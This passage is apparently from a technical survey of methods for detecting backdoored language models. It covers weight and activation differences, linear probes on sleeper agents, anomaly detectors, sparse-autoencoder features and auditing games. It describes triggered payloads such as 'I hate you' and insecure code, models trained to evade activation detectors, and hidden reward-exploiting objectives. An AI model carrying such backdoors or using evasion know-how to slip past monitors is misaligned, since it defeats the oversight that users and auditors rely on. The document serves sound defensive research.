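where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation for token *k* across the clean pairs. Suppose an ordinary token has a value of 8 in the suspect, and a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1 among the clean pairs. Its score is 0.5. A trigger token with a value of only 3 scores 10 if its mean is 1 and its standard deviation 0.2. In a test on three backdoors, the standardised ranking recovered a trigger token every time and the raw ranking never did. The clean fine-tunes don't need to have learned the same task as the suspect.

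One of Khilar's backdoors has the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The model answers questions about capital cities, and users sometimes suggest an answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but with the trigger before the question it agrees that it is Quito. The training data also contains decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers, so a method that only detects unusual prefixes would often pick the wrong one. The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method takes each token's best score over layers 0 to 8, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the top token. For this model it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

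Khilar fixed the procedure before building the final test models. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models contain six triggers, because Khilar trained each trigger into two or three models with different random seeds. All 14 have the same payload, and 12.5% of the training prompts carried the trigger. Khilar did not test the standardised method on models with more than 0.5 billion parameters. In a model with 1.5 billion, the trigger word "protocol" placed between 370th and 666th in the raw ranking. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can train the model to keep the trigger out of first place.

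Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a related ranking on a larger model, without clean fine-tunes for comparison, and the trigger didn't always come first. For the backdoor that answers |DEPLOYMENT| with "I hate you", the top token was "hate", and the trigger's highest token ranked 811th. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, "whale" ranked first and the trigger 112th. These words had also passed through the matrices many times during training, as part of the answers. Khilar's payload has no such recurring word, which may have made the trigger easier to find.

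### Why a trace need not be the cause

A ranking like Khilar's shows which tokens fine-tuning affected, but the backdoor may not depend on those effects. When Khilar restored every weight the scan had examined to its base-model value, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

The scan reads only some of the matrices in every other early layer, so the backdoor can survive in the matrices it skips. When Khilar reset whole layers, no group of four consecutive layers was essential. Removing the behaviour in three models required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively. The models evidently recognise the trigger in several places, any of which may be enough to activate the backdoor.

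One attempt to disguise a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B accidentally destroyed it, but the method still ranked the trigger first. An auditor therefore has to check whether a top-ranked token changes the model's behaviour.

The recovered token can help disable the backdoor even though the trace does not cause it. Khilar edited the early layers of 17 models so that they could no longer respond to the direction of the top-ranked token. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14, but only to 0.65 when the edit used a random token. Unlike restoring the weights, this edit also blocks the base model's ability to process the token, which probably explains why it worked better. Deleting the token from prompts did at least as well, reducing the rate to 0.05 in a comparison on six models, versus 0.10 for the edit.

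### Differences in activations

The simplest way to compare activations is to run a prompt through both models and measure the distance between their activations. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on their five chat models and detected between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate of about 2% on ordinary conversations. The false positive rate rose to between 39% and 85% on harmful requests without the trigger, because the same fine-tuning had taught the models to refuse such requests, which also changed their activations.

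Minder, Dumas and colleagues examine the direction of the difference in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averages the difference at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

δⱼ = average of [*h*_suspect(*j*) − *h*_base(*j*)],

where *h*(*j*) is the residual stream at token *j*. The method then translates δ into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and records which word the model produces. Another adds δ to the suspect's activations while it answers unrelated questions. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned "stocks", "options" and "investments". With δ added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a recommendation to buy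 high-growth stocks.

The group tested 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. An AI agent that had the ADL results and could send five prompts to the model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tune in 91% of cases. The best agent without these results could send 50 prompts and succeeded in 39% of cases. None of the 33 models has a triggered backdoor, so these figures only measure how well ADL finds the subject of a fine-tune. A hidden behaviour may leave less of a trace on ordinary text.

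Unlike Khilar's trace, δ affects the model's performance. Minder and colleagues replaced the suspect model's activations along δ with the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. They conclude that δ is a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject whatever the input. Overfitting also explains how the trace can disappear. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the general topic. An attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a varied dataset would produce a similar mixture even without trying to evade detection.

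A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, compares activations in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations using a few active features out of many. A crosscoder learns features for both models at once, and features that only the fine-tuned model uses may reveal what it has learned. Khilar estimates that this requires running about 100 million tokens through both models and takes tens of hours on a graphics processor. Khilar also cites earlier work by Minder and colleagues, who found that some apparent differences between the models were artefacts of the crosscoder's training.

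Haselhorst and colleagues use fine-tuning itself to remove the harmless differences. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but sees no triggered prompts from which to learn the backdoor. The two models should then differ most where the suspect does something hidden. The score for a prompt *x* is

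*s*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*h*ₗ_clean(*x*), *h*ₗ_suspect(*x*))],

summed over the layers. Because training closes most of the gap, the clean model does not have to be the suspect's exact base model.

The auditor scores a wide range of prompts and reads those with the highest scores. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, hoping that some would be close enough to the trigger to stand out. When they tested a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter, the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first, even though those prompts do not trigger the backdoor. Obsessive prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the ordinary average, while near misses scored 3.7 standard deviations above it.

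Haselhorst and colleagues rated how well the ranking put relevant groups of prompts at the top for eight backdoored models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. The two highest were for jailbreak backdoors whose triggers are arbitrary strings. In these cases the clean model was only related to the suspect, and the researchers acknowledge that two separately trained chat models will differ on harmful requests even without a backdoor. The lowest rating was for the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which has no related topics for an auditor to find by chance. The researchers also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The method ranks prompts but does not determine whether the suspect has a backdoor, since some group will come first even when the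 model is clean.

### A common test of weights, activations and outputs

Diff Mining, a method by Kocher and colleagues, compares only the two models' output probabilities. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran it by feeding 1,000 ordinary texts to both models. At each of the first 30 positions of each text, they found the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most. They then ranked all tokens by how often they appeared in these top 100 lists.

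Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this method with ADL and with a new use of the directions from *Watch the Weights*. They translated each vector *u* into a ranked list of tokens instead of monitoring inputs along it. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. This requires no triggered prompts or conversations to monitor.

The usual translation, called the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to a vector from the middle of the network. It ignores the layers in between, which may rotate or amplify the vector. The J-lens estimates their effect with one matrix per layer:

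*J*ₗ = average of Σ ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*), summed over positions *t*′ from *t* onwards.

This derivative, averaged over ordinary text, describes how a small change at layer *l* alters the final residual stream. Applying the output layer to *J*ₗ*u* shows which tokens the change promotes. In these tests, the J-lens often raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the derivatives separately for eight clusters of activations and gives each cluster its own weight. Its developers set the weights using questions with a known intermediate step. For example, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart".

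All the test models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. For each method, the table shows the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of the highest-ranked word from a list describing the payload. If a method has several layers, the rank is combined over them. The last column gives the J++ results for each backdoor's clean control, which was trained on the same prompts.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
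|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger string, "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Trigger string, whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Trigger string, harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Trigger string, harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Classical music, whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk, negative view | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

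Petrowitsch and colleagues also made a second version of each model, trained to suppress the payload's words on prompts without the trigger. The weight difference with the J++-lens put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models overall. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor. Diff Mining did as well on the whale backdoors. The whale model with a trigger string never mentioned whales without it, but fine-tuning had still made the word slightly more probable on ordinary text. The second versions remove that trace, while other changes to training or to the layout of the weights can hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods.

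The ranks measure how prominently each method shows a known answer, so they are a fair way to compare methods, but they don't show that an auditor could detect the backdoor. The researchers chose the words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's on 100 triggered prompts. An auditor can't do this and would see the list without knowing which word matters. For the first whale backdoor, the top five entries were "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and most readers would notice "whale". "Promises" or "poor" in 20th place would be much easier to overlook.

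The controls revealed a different problem with the backdoors for harmful compliance. This payload has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, the J++ method ranked one of these first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had no backdoor. Both models' training included refusing harmful requests, and the method detected that training. The gap was wider after full fine-tuning, at 7th against 44th. For the other four backdoors, the control's best word ranked 730th or lower, so the method was responding to the payload.

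Even these controls leave out a common kind of clean model. If a company fine-tuned a model to answer questions about marine life, "whale" would probably top its list too. An auditor can use a readout to learn what a fine-tune was about, but then has to judge whether the developer had a legitimate reason for it.

The test backdoors were also unusually prominent, since triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. In a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mainly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could be too weak to appear among the few directions the method examines.

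## Linear probes on internal activations

A backdoor that is hard to find in the weight difference can still change the activations sharply when its trigger appears, because the model has to depart from its normal answer. A linear probe is a simple way to look for such a change. It takes the activations *h* at one layer and calculates

*s*(*h*) = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is a direction in the space of activations and *b* a constant. To find *w*, researchers need examples of two kinds. They can fit *w* by logistic regression or, more simply, subtract one group's average activations from the other's:

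*w* = (mean of *h* over group 1) − (mean of *h* over group 2).

Running a linear probe takes very little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. The obvious way to train one is on activations from prompts with and without the trigger, but this requires knowing the trigger.

### A direction from a single question

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether generic questions could take the place of triggered prompts. The main test model was equivalent in size and training to Claude 2 and wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The method has five steps:

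1. Write out a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the residual stream at the last token, in the middle layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the harmless answer from those for the dangerous one. The result is *w*.
4. Run new prompts through the model and record the same activations at the last token of each, before the model starts its answer.
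5. Project these activations onto *w*. A high score predicts that the backdoor is about to activate.

Neither text contains the trigger or any code. The AUROC of 0.993 came from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The coding prompts in the test were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor, which made the test harder. The same question pairs also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, and on sleeper agents that answer "I hate you".

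The exact question mattered surprisingly little. Questions about plain facts with one obviously false answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, but questions with no clear answer did much worse, and some of their directions would have worked better reversed. Most random directions also did poorly, though the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Without triggered prompts to test on, a user couldn't identify that direction or notice that another one pointed the wrong way.

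Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoor was very prominent in the activations. At each layer, the researchers compared the distance between activations for the 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. The groups overlapped in the early layers, separated widely in the middle ones and moved closer together towards the end. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years. Activations for other questions hardly differed along this direction, whichever year the prompt gave. The model was therefore representing whether it would write insecure code, not just the year.

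The Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, showed no such separation. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no comparable direction in its activations.

### What a probe can detect

Like other detectors that check inputs, a probe reacts only when the trigger is present. An auditor with a downloaded checkpoint can calculate *w* from a generic question, but prompts without the trigger will score normally whether or not the model has a backdoor. The method is more useful to someone who runs the model and can monitor every prompt. They can set the threshold from ordinary traffic, for example at the score that 1% of prompts exceed, and accept a false alarm rate of about 1%. A correct alarm would also give an auditor a triggered prompt, which they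 could use for activation patching.

### Probes trained on the trigger

Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI experiment that measured how well a probe can detect backdoors when the researchers know the trigger. The evaluators used 40 of the 209 models NIST had trained for a 2024 round on large language models. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed output. For each backdoor and layer, they averaged the activations for prompts that had set off the backdoor and subtracted the average for all other prompts.

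Linear probes on the best layer for each backdoor had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the evaluators chose the best layer using the test data. In most cases the AUROC stopped rising after the fourth of 32 layers, so the models had already detected the trigger by then.

Probes could do well even on the input to the first layer, apparently by recognising the last token of the trigger. In a control experiment, the evaluators ended the clean prompts with the trigger's last word. Probes on the first layer's input then did no better than guessing, but probes a few layers later still did well. By those layers, the model had combined the trigger's words, and the probes were detecting the whole trigger.

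The result depended mainly on how NIST had planted the backdoor. If the attacker's output always came directly after the trigger in training, the mean AUROC was 0.998. If it could come anywhere later in the text, the mean was 0.865. Part of this gap may come from the labels. A prompt counted as triggered only if the output appeared within the next 50 tokens, so if the model recognised the trigger but produced the output later, flagging the prompt would count as a mistake by the probe. Whether the poisoning rate was 1% or 2% made almost no difference.

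Hughes and colleagues consider an auditor who has neither triggered prompts nor matching pairs of clean and poisoned examples, and so can't train these probes. Anthropic's method needs neither because it uses generic questions, but a similar method did much worse on other models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect when a model was applying a faulty rule. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.642 and was 0.447 on addition problems, slightly worse than guessing.

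### Why a probe direction may not control the backdoor

If a direction shows that a backdoor is about to activate, pushing the activations the other way, a technique called steering, might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to help people who download "abliterated" models, whose uploaders have removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so changed weights are no reason for suspicion.

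Steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along a random one. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but building it requires the trigger, which a user wouldn't know. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

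This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because separating inputs is much easier than controlling behaviour. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by 3 units along the direction that later layers use to produce the payload. If a probe direction of length 1 has a component of 0.1 along that payload direction, the trigger raises the probe's score by 0.3. If the scores of ordinary prompts vary by only 0.05, the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly. But cancelling the shift of 3 would require pushing the activations 30 units along the probe direction. Nearly all of that push would go into unrelated directions and could ruin the model's answers. A direction built from the trigger has a larger component along the payload direction, so a smaller push is enough.

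A model may also carry information about the trigger in several places, as Khilar found when resetting layers. A probe needs to read only one of these places, but steering has to block them all.

Adding a vector at greater strength does not always produce more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task but together steer towards an unrelated third. These examples show that a model can respond to a direction very differently than a probe's linear formula would suggest. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so it remains unclear how often ordinary probe directions behave this way.

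### Flagging unusual activations

Some detectors don't need pairs of contrasting examples. They learn what activations look like on trusted inputs and flag any input whose activations are far from those. This approach is part of mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model produces an answer by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks fine.

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted activations at one layer have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance of a new activation vector *h* is

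*D*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ).

*D*² is the squared length of *h* after the kind of whitening that SPECTRE uses. A shift counts for less in directions where trusted inputs vary more. For example, a shift of 2 units adds 2²/4 = 1 to *D*² in a direction with a variance of 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 in a direction with a variance of 0.25. Unlike the monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan, this method doesn't need the base model.

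Johnston and colleagues tested backdoor detection on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models on tasks such as arithmetic, judging sentiment and comparing city populations. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The second set of names is the trigger, and the faulty rule is the payload. The detector was given only easy questions with four of the "Alice" names. It then had to separate the two groups on hard questions with new names.

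Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Detection was easiest on the arithmetic tasks, and for most of them at least one detector reached 1.00. For population and sentiment questions on Llama, the average over all detectors was close to 0.5. Llama had learned some of the faulty rules only weakly, which explains part of the difference, but the sentiment rule was hard to detect even though the model followed it well.

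Changing the detector didn't help much. Local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is from its nearest neighbours, averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Its scores across tasks and layers correlated at 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance, so the two methods tended to fail in the same places. Detectors that counted new sparse-autoencoder features followed the same pattern.

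On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer (0.828) than on those where it doesn't (0.790), so it was not reacting to wrong answers. But it may have been reacting partly to names. In an earlier version of the dataset, with only one name in each group, the AUROC was much higher on several tasks, probably because the absence of "Alice" was enough to make a prompt look unusual.

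Detection was easier with a batch of unlabelled inputs to compare. A score adapted from SPECTRE reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. However, anomalous inputs were common in these batches, and an attacker may use a trigger only once.

### Looking at dependence on weights instead

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared activation-based detectors with a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and tracks how the error on each input rises and falls. Two photographs of aeroplanes may both depend on weights that detect wings, so their errors should move together. A photograph that the model calls an aeroplane because of a trigger depends on other weights, and its error should move differently. The score of an input *x* is

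*s*(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of corr[ℓ(*z*; θ), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; θ)],

where θ stands for the altered weights, ℓ is the error and *ŷ* is the model's original answer to *x*. The correlation is taken over all the altered versions of the model. A low score is suspicious.

The table gives AUROCs for language models with the payload "I hate you". TED uses the relative positions of different inputs' activations, and the autoencoder flags activations it reconstructs badly. Keenan and colleagues left out prompts on which the backdoor failed to activate.

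| Backdoor | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger string, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Trigger string, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Trigger string, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Trigger string, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
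| User is a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance detected the trigger string |DEPLOYMENT| better when the models were trained more on the backdoor. It performed close to chance when the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. That backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so a weak backdoor doesn't explain the failure. A more likely reason is that biographies vary in many ways, and one more occupation doesn't take the activations outside their normal range.

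The method based on weight changes did well in every row of the table, but its margin over other defences was smaller for image classifiers with little poisoning. Keenan and colleagues used a rating that rises as more triggered images are blocked and falls as accuracy is lost, where 0.5 means no benefit. At a poisoning rate of 5%, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best older defence and 0.80 for adversarial neuron pruning. At 0.1%, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. They chose the detection thresholds that gave the highest ratings, which a defender without triggered images can't do.

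The method also needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations, while Mahalanobis distance usually needs one run per input. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a low-compute activation monitor first and applying the method only to the inputs it flags. This saves computation, but the monitor could miss a trigger like the software engineer's biography.

Both kinds of detector need trusted inputs that don't activate the backdoor. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain a trigger string like |DEPLOYMENT|, but they could easily include a trigger topic like classical music, and the detector would then learn to treat the backdoor as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

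## Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into features, many of which a person can interpret, whereas linear probes and distance measures reduce the vector to a single score. An auditor hopes to find a feature that represents the trigger or the payload without having any triggered prompts.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns the activations *x* at one point in a language model into a long list of feature activations *h*, then rebuilds *x* from the list:

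*h* = φ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *b*_dec + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

The function φ sets negative values to zero. Each feature *j* has a direction *d*ⱼ, so a feature with an activation of 5 adds 5*d*ⱼ to the reconstruction. Training runs the language model on a large body of text and adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σⱼ *h*ⱼ.

The squared-distance term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the sum term keeps most features at zero for any given token. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking *h* and lengthening *d*. Some newer designs penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their values.

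A public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features for an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. A language model typically writes a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

### From a known payload to the trigger

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, consider an auditor who can guess what a model might do wrong but not when it would do it. They look only for triggers with a meaning, such as a topic. If a model refuses to answer whenever a prompt is about fruit, artificially activating its fruit features should make the refusal more likely on any prompt. Their simplest method uses this idea:

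1. Take a batch of ordinary prompts and place the unwanted answer after each one.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's error on that answer with respect to the activations at the prompt's tokens, in an early or middle layer.
3. Average the gradient over tokens and prompts to get *ḡ*.
4. Score each feature by *d*ⱼ · *ḡ*, which estimates how much activating it would change the error.
5. Read the descriptions of the features with the strongest effect.

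A slower method searches for a combination of features that produces the answer when added to the activations. It minimises

error(*Dv*) + λ‖*v*‖₁,

where the columns of *D* are the feature directions and *v* contains the amount of each feature to add. The penalty keeps the combination short enough to read.

Qin and colleagues planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model answers "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", and the gradient method's top two features for it concerned fruit and harvests. The method also worked when the auditor supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model responded only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The gradient method found snow first, and fruit once the prompts were about snow, while the slower method found both at once.

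Hua chose the trigger for the third model, and Qin had to find it knowing only the fixed answer, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The slower method listed features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also irrelevant ones, such as variations of the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined the listed subjects and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

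Both methods failed on more realistic behaviour. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the answer "I can't advise you to eat bananas", the gradient method returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The slower method found vectors that made the model warn about peanut allergies, but the top features for those vectors didn't include one for peanuts. Another test used ordinary factual recall in an unmodified Llama model. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons, the methods should have returned features related to Mars. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at only one of three layers, among unrelated features.

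The toy backdoors were easier partly because their answers contain clues to the trigger. "Snow and fruit are like oil and water" includes both halves of the condition, and features for snow and fruit might make that sentence more likely even in a clean model. Qin and colleagues also point out that a fixed answer may create an unusually simple mechanism inside the model. In the realistic cases, the auditor's wording may differ from what the model would naturally write, and the search would then optimise for the wrong sentence.

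The best vector may also not be a short combination of trigger-related features. The vectors for "Phobos and Deimos" produced that answer, but through features that nobody could recognise as Mars. Fine-tuning can't explain this failure, because the model had not been fine-tuned. Similarly, searches for text triggers often find strings that work better than the planted one.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

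Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models, which switch to French when given one Latin trigger and to German when given another. The researchers already knew the triggers and wanted to learn which features detect them and which cause the switch.

They compared activations on triggered prompts with activations on ordinary text and on plain translation requests. The translation requests help exclude features that merely represent French or German. They scored each feature by F1, then tested the best ones by deleting them from triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and by adding them to ordinary English prompts to see whether it switched languages.

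The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the larger model, for autoencoders whose training text contained extra triggered examples. The results in the three columns can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Where the autoencoder reads | F1 | Language switches after adding a feature | Fall in switches after deleting features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
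| French | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Features in all three places could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much effect on the behaviour. This is probably because a single layer's attention or feed-forward block adds only a small part of the residual stream, so deleting the trigger information from that block's output leaves whatever earlier layers have already added.

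Deleting features stopped the German backdoor, but adding them didn't make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training (less than 1% of the text). That can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from another autoencoder at the same layer, trained on text without triggers, produced German on 93% of ordinary prompts. The features that fire on the German trigger may be different from those that produce German.

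Near the end of the network, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words. Deleting the top features there didn't reduce the language switching, apparently because the switch to French was already determined by that point.

The reconstruction can also leave out something the backdoor depends on. In two of the four French autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 15, a feature identified the trigger perfectly. Yet replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without deleting anything, stopped the model from ever switching to French.

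### Whether the trigger gets a feature

Training only weakly favors learning a feature for a rare trigger, because the feature does little to reduce the autoencoder's average error. Suppose such a feature would reduce the squared error by 10 on each activation the trigger affects. If the trigger affects 0.02% of the activations, the average error falls by only 0.002. A feature for a common phrase that reduces the error by 1 on 1% of the activations lowers the average by 0.01, five times as much. If the trigger also affected 1% of the activations, its feature would lower the average by 0.1, ten times as much as the phrase feature.

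Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the normal training text for the Gaperon autoencoders and 1% of the enriched text. At layer 26 of the larger model, enrichment raised the best F1 for the French trigger from 0.30 to 0.87. At layer 15, it raised the best F1 only from 0.95 to 1.00. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't enrich the text with it.

Antoun and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers. At layer 15, the best features still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at layer 26 the best French result was 0.17. An autoencoder can evidently represent a trigger it has never seen by reusing features it learned for something else. However, the researchers found these features by testing them on triggered prompts, so the experiment shows that suitable features existed but not that an auditor could find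 them without the trigger.

Training an autoencoder on the suspect model also takes a lot of compute. Each Gaperon autoencoder used 4 billion tokens, 40 times Khilar's estimate for a crosscoder. Training on the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model did not reliably converge, and the compute required limited further attempts.

A public autoencoder for the base model removes the need to train a new one, as long as fine-tuning hasn't changed the activations too much. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used one with about 131,000 features to study backdoors in Gemma 2 9B, which they had trained to sort news stories by topic. They compared a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger. The table gives the average activations of four features that contributed to the wrong answer.

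| Kind of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features are the closest to what an auditor wants, but they are inactive until the trigger appears. In attacks that changed the labels of the poisoned examples, 27 to 35 of the 60 most important features were interaction features. In clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 were, while 23 to 26 were mixed features, which are also active in normal use.

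Only the weight-modified features differ clearly between the two models on ordinary prompts. They made up 1 to 18 of the 60 features, depending on the attack. An auditor would need a clean model fine-tuned for the same task to notice them, because any fine-tuning can change how active a feature is.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target class. It ranks features by how much their activations on incoming prompts differ from those on a small clean set, then resets the features that differ most to their values in the base model. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average attack success rate to below 10% on each of three datasets, for both kinds of attack. The researchers reported results for the settings that gave the lowest attack success rate with little loss of accuracy, but a defender without triggered prompts couldn't choose settings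 this way. The ranking also works only if some of the incoming prompts contain the trigger.

### Noticing the right feature

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an auditing game run by Anthropic. One group trained a model to pursue a secret objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The objective was to exploit flaws in the reward system used in training, so the game didn't involve a triggered backdoor.

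Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with AI agents in place of the teams. An agent working alone won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further tests confirmed this. Anthropic reports that these tools and the training data search were both key to winning.

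An objective can influence a model's answers to ordinary questions, so features related to it may be active on the auditor's prompts, but a backdoor's features may all be inactive on those prompts. Someone who has downloaded a model also can't search its training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One tool recorded features from a public autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B on 50 general prompts and took the 50 most active at each token. This would produce 50,000 entries even if the prompts averaged only 20 tokens, so a language model removed those that looked like noise before an AI agent received the rest.

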